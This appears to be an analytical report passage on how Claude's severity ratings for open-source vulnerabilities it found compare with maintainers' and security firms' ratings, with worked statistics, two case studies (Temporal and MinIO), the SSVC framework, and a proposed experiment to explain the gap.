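The raters may also have used different scales. In a June post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) pointed out that the ledger gives severity levels but not the CVSS answers behind them. If Claude rates a flaw critical and the maintainer rates it medium, readers can't tell whether the two disagree about how hard the attack is, how much damage it does, or how to turn those answers into a level.

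### The 27 published flaws

The smallest and most detailed comparison covers the 27 repaired flaws whose details the ledger had published by late May. Echo, which sells software supply chain security, compared Claude's ratings of these flaws with later ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
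|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Later rating | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Echo counted 14 mismatches. Claude's rating was too high in 13 of them and too low in one, a flaw in a small data-processing tool called jq. One of Claude's eight critical ratings matched the real decision.

The totals help show whether a mismatch means any difference in level or only a large one. If low counts as 1 and critical as 4, Claude's ratings add up to 85 and the later ones to 70, a net fall of 15 levels. The jq flaw must have risen from medium to high, because Claude gave no low ratings and the only flaw later rated critical was one Claude had also rated critical. The 13 overrated flaws therefore fell by 16 levels in total. The Temporal flaw fell by three levels and the MinIO flaw by two, so each of the other 11 fell by exactly one. Only one table of Claude's ratings against the later ones is consistent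 with these figures.

| Claude's rating | Later: critical | Later: high | Later: medium | Later: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The totals are consistent with counting any difference in level as a mismatch. But the later ratings mix maintainers' ratings with independent CVSS scores. Anthropic's dashboard still listed its only jq flaw as medium in November, so whether Claude underrated that flaw depends on whose rating is used as the reference.

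Claude's rating matched the later one for 13 of the 27 flaws (48%). About 38% would match by chance, so kappa is about 0.16. With so few flaws, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 either way, so the true kappa could be anywhere from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement.

Rating every flaw "high" would have done better here, matching 16 of the 27 (59%). In the November table, the same rule matches the firms on only 65% of the flaws, while Claude matches them on 88%.

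For a team deciding what to repair first, the order of the ratings matters more than their exact level. Six of the eight flaws that Claude rated critical ended up high or critical (75%), compared with 11 of the other 19 (58%). A team that started with the flaws Claude rated critical would have done slightly better than one that chose at random, but the difference could easily be due to luck.

The small sample and the large one from May gave similar results on one measure. Of the 23 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, 16 (70%) stayed at those levels, compared with the firms' 69%.

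### Two ratings that fell a long way

Temporal is a program that companies use to run long sequences of tasks, such as handling an order from payment to delivery. Each sequence is called a workflow. One installation can serve several teams or customers, and it keeps their workflows in separate areas called namespaces.

Claude found that when Temporal's server received a request to change many workflows at once, it checked the namespace ID but not the namespace name. An attacker could supply their own namespace's ID with the name of another customer's namespace, and the server would use its own administrator rights to alter or delete that customer's workflows. Claude rated this critical, but Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10.

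According to NIST's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, the attacker needs permission to make changes in a namespace on the same installation and has to know or guess the ID of each workflow they want to attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5199* adds that the attack works only if the server's internal parts are set up to trust one another across namespaces. According to the CVSS answers in RedGem's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation_CVE-2026-5199*, the attacker can't read any data and can do only limited damage to the workflows.

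Part of the fall may come from the scoring scale. Temporal's score uses CVSS 4.0. The closest equivalent answers in CVSS 3.1 give a score between 4.2 and 4.9, which is medium. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and still report different severity levels.

No firm had triaged Claude's rating either. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) shows that Claude found the flaw by reading the code and that nobody had reproduced it when the report went out. The maintainers had released a fix on 15 April, more than three weeks before Anthropic sent them the report.

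MinIO stores files across one or more computers. Claude found that a request sent through the channel these computers use to communicate could read files outside the storage folders. Claude rated the flaw critical, the security firm rated it high and the maintainer rated it medium, according to Vulners' copy of the original ledger entry.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026), the attacker must already hold a token signed with the installation's main password, and the flaw affects only installations that run on several computers. Anyone with that password can already read everything in storage. The flaw also lets the attacker read other files on the computer that MinIO's own account can open, but not change anything. Anthropic withdrew this report from the ledger in August, as its *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) records, so later summaries may leave it out.

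The maintainers' ratings aren't right for every user either. Suppose one company uses Temporal only for its own staff, while another sells a service that gives each customer a namespace on the same installation. Any customer of the second company already has the access the attack requires. If the server has the risky settings and the workflow IDs are easy to guess, that company should treat the flaw as much more serious than "low".

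### Missing facts, poor weighing or cautious maintainers?

Anthropic attributes the gap to Claude's lack of context, such as a project's severity rules. Help Net Security similarly argues that severity depends on how people install the software and what access an attacker needs, both of which are hard to learn from the code.

This is plausible for some facts, such as how many companies give each customer a namespace, which the code can't show. But MinIO's program has to check the token before it answers the request, so the need for the token should be visible in the code. Claude's report on Temporal names the internal component that grants administrator rights, but doesn't mention that only some installations use it or that an attacker has to know the workflow IDs. In both cases, Claude probably had access to at least some of the facts that lowered the rating.

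Claude may therefore have failed to look for these facts, or found them and given them too little weight. Models tested on the medical benchmark ER-Reason also had trouble weighing evidence. Garrity suggests a simpler cause. Claude may have been told only to rate severity, without more specific guidance. An expert's instructions could tell it to list the access an attacker needs before choosing a level. If that closed the gap, much of the problem would be that Claude lacked a checklist for rating flaws.

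Maintainers may also have their own reasons to rate flaws low. A critical rating alarms users and calls for an urgent repair, often by volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A low rating could reduce the pressure from users, but it wouldn't free maintainers from Anthropic's timetable, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* applies its terms however the maintainer classifies the flaw.

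There is some evidence that software makers give their own flaws lower severity ratings than outsiders do. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HashiCorp Inc* (2025) includes a flaw that HashiCorp said an attacker would need high privileges to exploit, while the government's analyst said an attacker would need none. This difference could arise because the company played down the flaw or because the analyst knew less about the software.

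The other raters have interests too. Anthropic hires the firms and promotes its model partly through the number of serious flaws the model finds. Echo and VulnCheck sell products that help companies decide which flaws to repair, so they benefit if people think AI ratings are unreliable. These interests are a good reason to want raters with no stake in the result, though they don't show that anyone rated or counted dishonestly.

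The security firms' ratings come closest to separating the explanations, because the firms have more context than Claude and don't have to repair anything. On MinIO, the firm's rating fell between Claude's and the maintainers', which fits a mixture of causes. A larger comparison would include every flaw rated by all three. If the firms usually agreed with the maintainers, Claude would be the outlier. If they usually agreed with Claude, either the maintainers rate flaws too low or the firms follow Claude's rating too closely.

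### Writing local context into the procedure

Some of these disagreements arise because a single severity level has to cover every place where the software runs. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids this by including questions about the organisation as well as the flaw. The version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses has four questions.

1. **Exploitation.** Are attackers already using the flaw, or is there a published method for doing so?
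2. **Automatable.** Could an attacker automate the attack and use it on many targets?
3. **Technical impact.** How much control or information would the attacker gain?
4. **Mission and wellbeing.** How badly would an attack hurt the organisation's work or people's safety?

A decision tree maps the answers to an action, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. Two companies can therefore agree on the first three answers and still act differently because their fourth answers differ.

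*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested whether models can answer these questions. The researchers gave 384 real flaws to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 12 styles of prompt. They compared the models' answers to the first three questions with CISA's published answers. CISA can't publish an answer to the fourth, because it depends on the organisation, so the researchers described three imaginary organisations with high, medium and low stakes. For a power plant, for example, the model should answer "high".

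| Question | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.82 |
| Automatable | about 0.69 |
| Mission and wellbeing | about 0.47 |

Gemini had the best result on all three questions. On mission and wellbeing, the other two models scored 0.28 or lower, below the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing at random among three equally common answers. Every prompt described the organisation, so a lack of local context doesn't explain the low scores.

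However, the reference answer for this question depended only on the organisation, not the flaw. A model might answer "low" on the grounds that a minor flaw in a power plant's photo software wouldn't endanger anyone, and it would be marked wrong. Some of the models' errors may therefore have been good judgment. Checking this would require practitioners to answer the same question for the same flaws and organisations.

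The reference answers for the other questions may also contain mistakes. For one flaw, CISA recorded no sign of exploitation, although a public database contained a method for attacking it. The researchers chose models that were small and cheap even at the time, and asked them only for the four answers, not for a final decision. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a leading model of late 2026 would use local facts.

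SSVC would still improve a ledger like Anthropic's. If Claude, the firm and the maintainer each published their answers to the first three questions, readers could see where they disagreed. Each company could then answer the fourth question for itself.

### Rating the same flaws again

An experiment could separate the explanations by asking Claude to rate the same flaws again, this time with the deployment facts. The researchers would choose 100 flaws that Claude had rated higher than the maintainer did and 100 that it had rated the same or lower. The second group is needed because a model that always lowered its rating on the second attempt would otherwise appear to be responding to the facts.

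Someone who hasn't seen any of the ratings would write a short fact sheet for each flaw, based on the project's documentation. For Temporal, it would list the permission an attacker needs, the workflow IDs and the server settings. It shouldn't call the attack unlikely or the damage minor, since that would give away the answer. Claude would then rate each flaw in four separate sessions:

- with the original material alone
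- with the fact sheet added
- with a sheet of the same length about facts that don't matter, such as the program's release history
- with no sheet, but with access to the documentation and an instruction to look up the conditions for the attack

The last session would show whether Claude can find the facts when it knows it needs them. The researchers should use a model whose training ended before the advisories came out and block its internet access, so that it can't repeat the maintainers' ratings.

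Independent practitioners would also rate the flaws using the original material and the fact sheet, without seeing anyone else's rating. They and Claude would answer the same version of the CVSS questions, and the researchers would rescore the maintainers' published answers on that version where possible. This would remove differences caused only by using different versions of CVSS.

| Explanation | Claude's rating with the fact sheet | Practitioners' rating with the fact sheet |
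|---|---|---|
| Claude lacked the facts | Falls to the maintainer's level | Matches the maintainer's |
| Claude weighs the facts badly | Stays too high | Matches the maintainer's |
| The maintainer rated the flaw too low | Stays above the maintainer's | Also above the maintainer's |

Suppose that, among the 100 overrated flaws, Claude matches the maintainers on 60 with the fact sheet and on 15 with the irrelevant one. The useful facts would then account for about 45 of the 100 disagreements, and the other 15 matches would come from asking again. Claude would still rate the remaining 40 flaws higher than the maintainers did. If the practitioners side with the maintainers on 30 of these, Claude probably weighs the facts badly there. If they side with Claude on the other 10, the maintainers probably rated those flaws too low.

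The researchers could also make a matched pair of cases by reversing one fact. In one version, only a company's own staff can use its Temporal installation, and in the other, every customer has a namespace in it. A model that accounts for how the flaw works should rate it as more severe in the second version, whereas one that has only learned to lower its ratings when given deployment facts would lower both.
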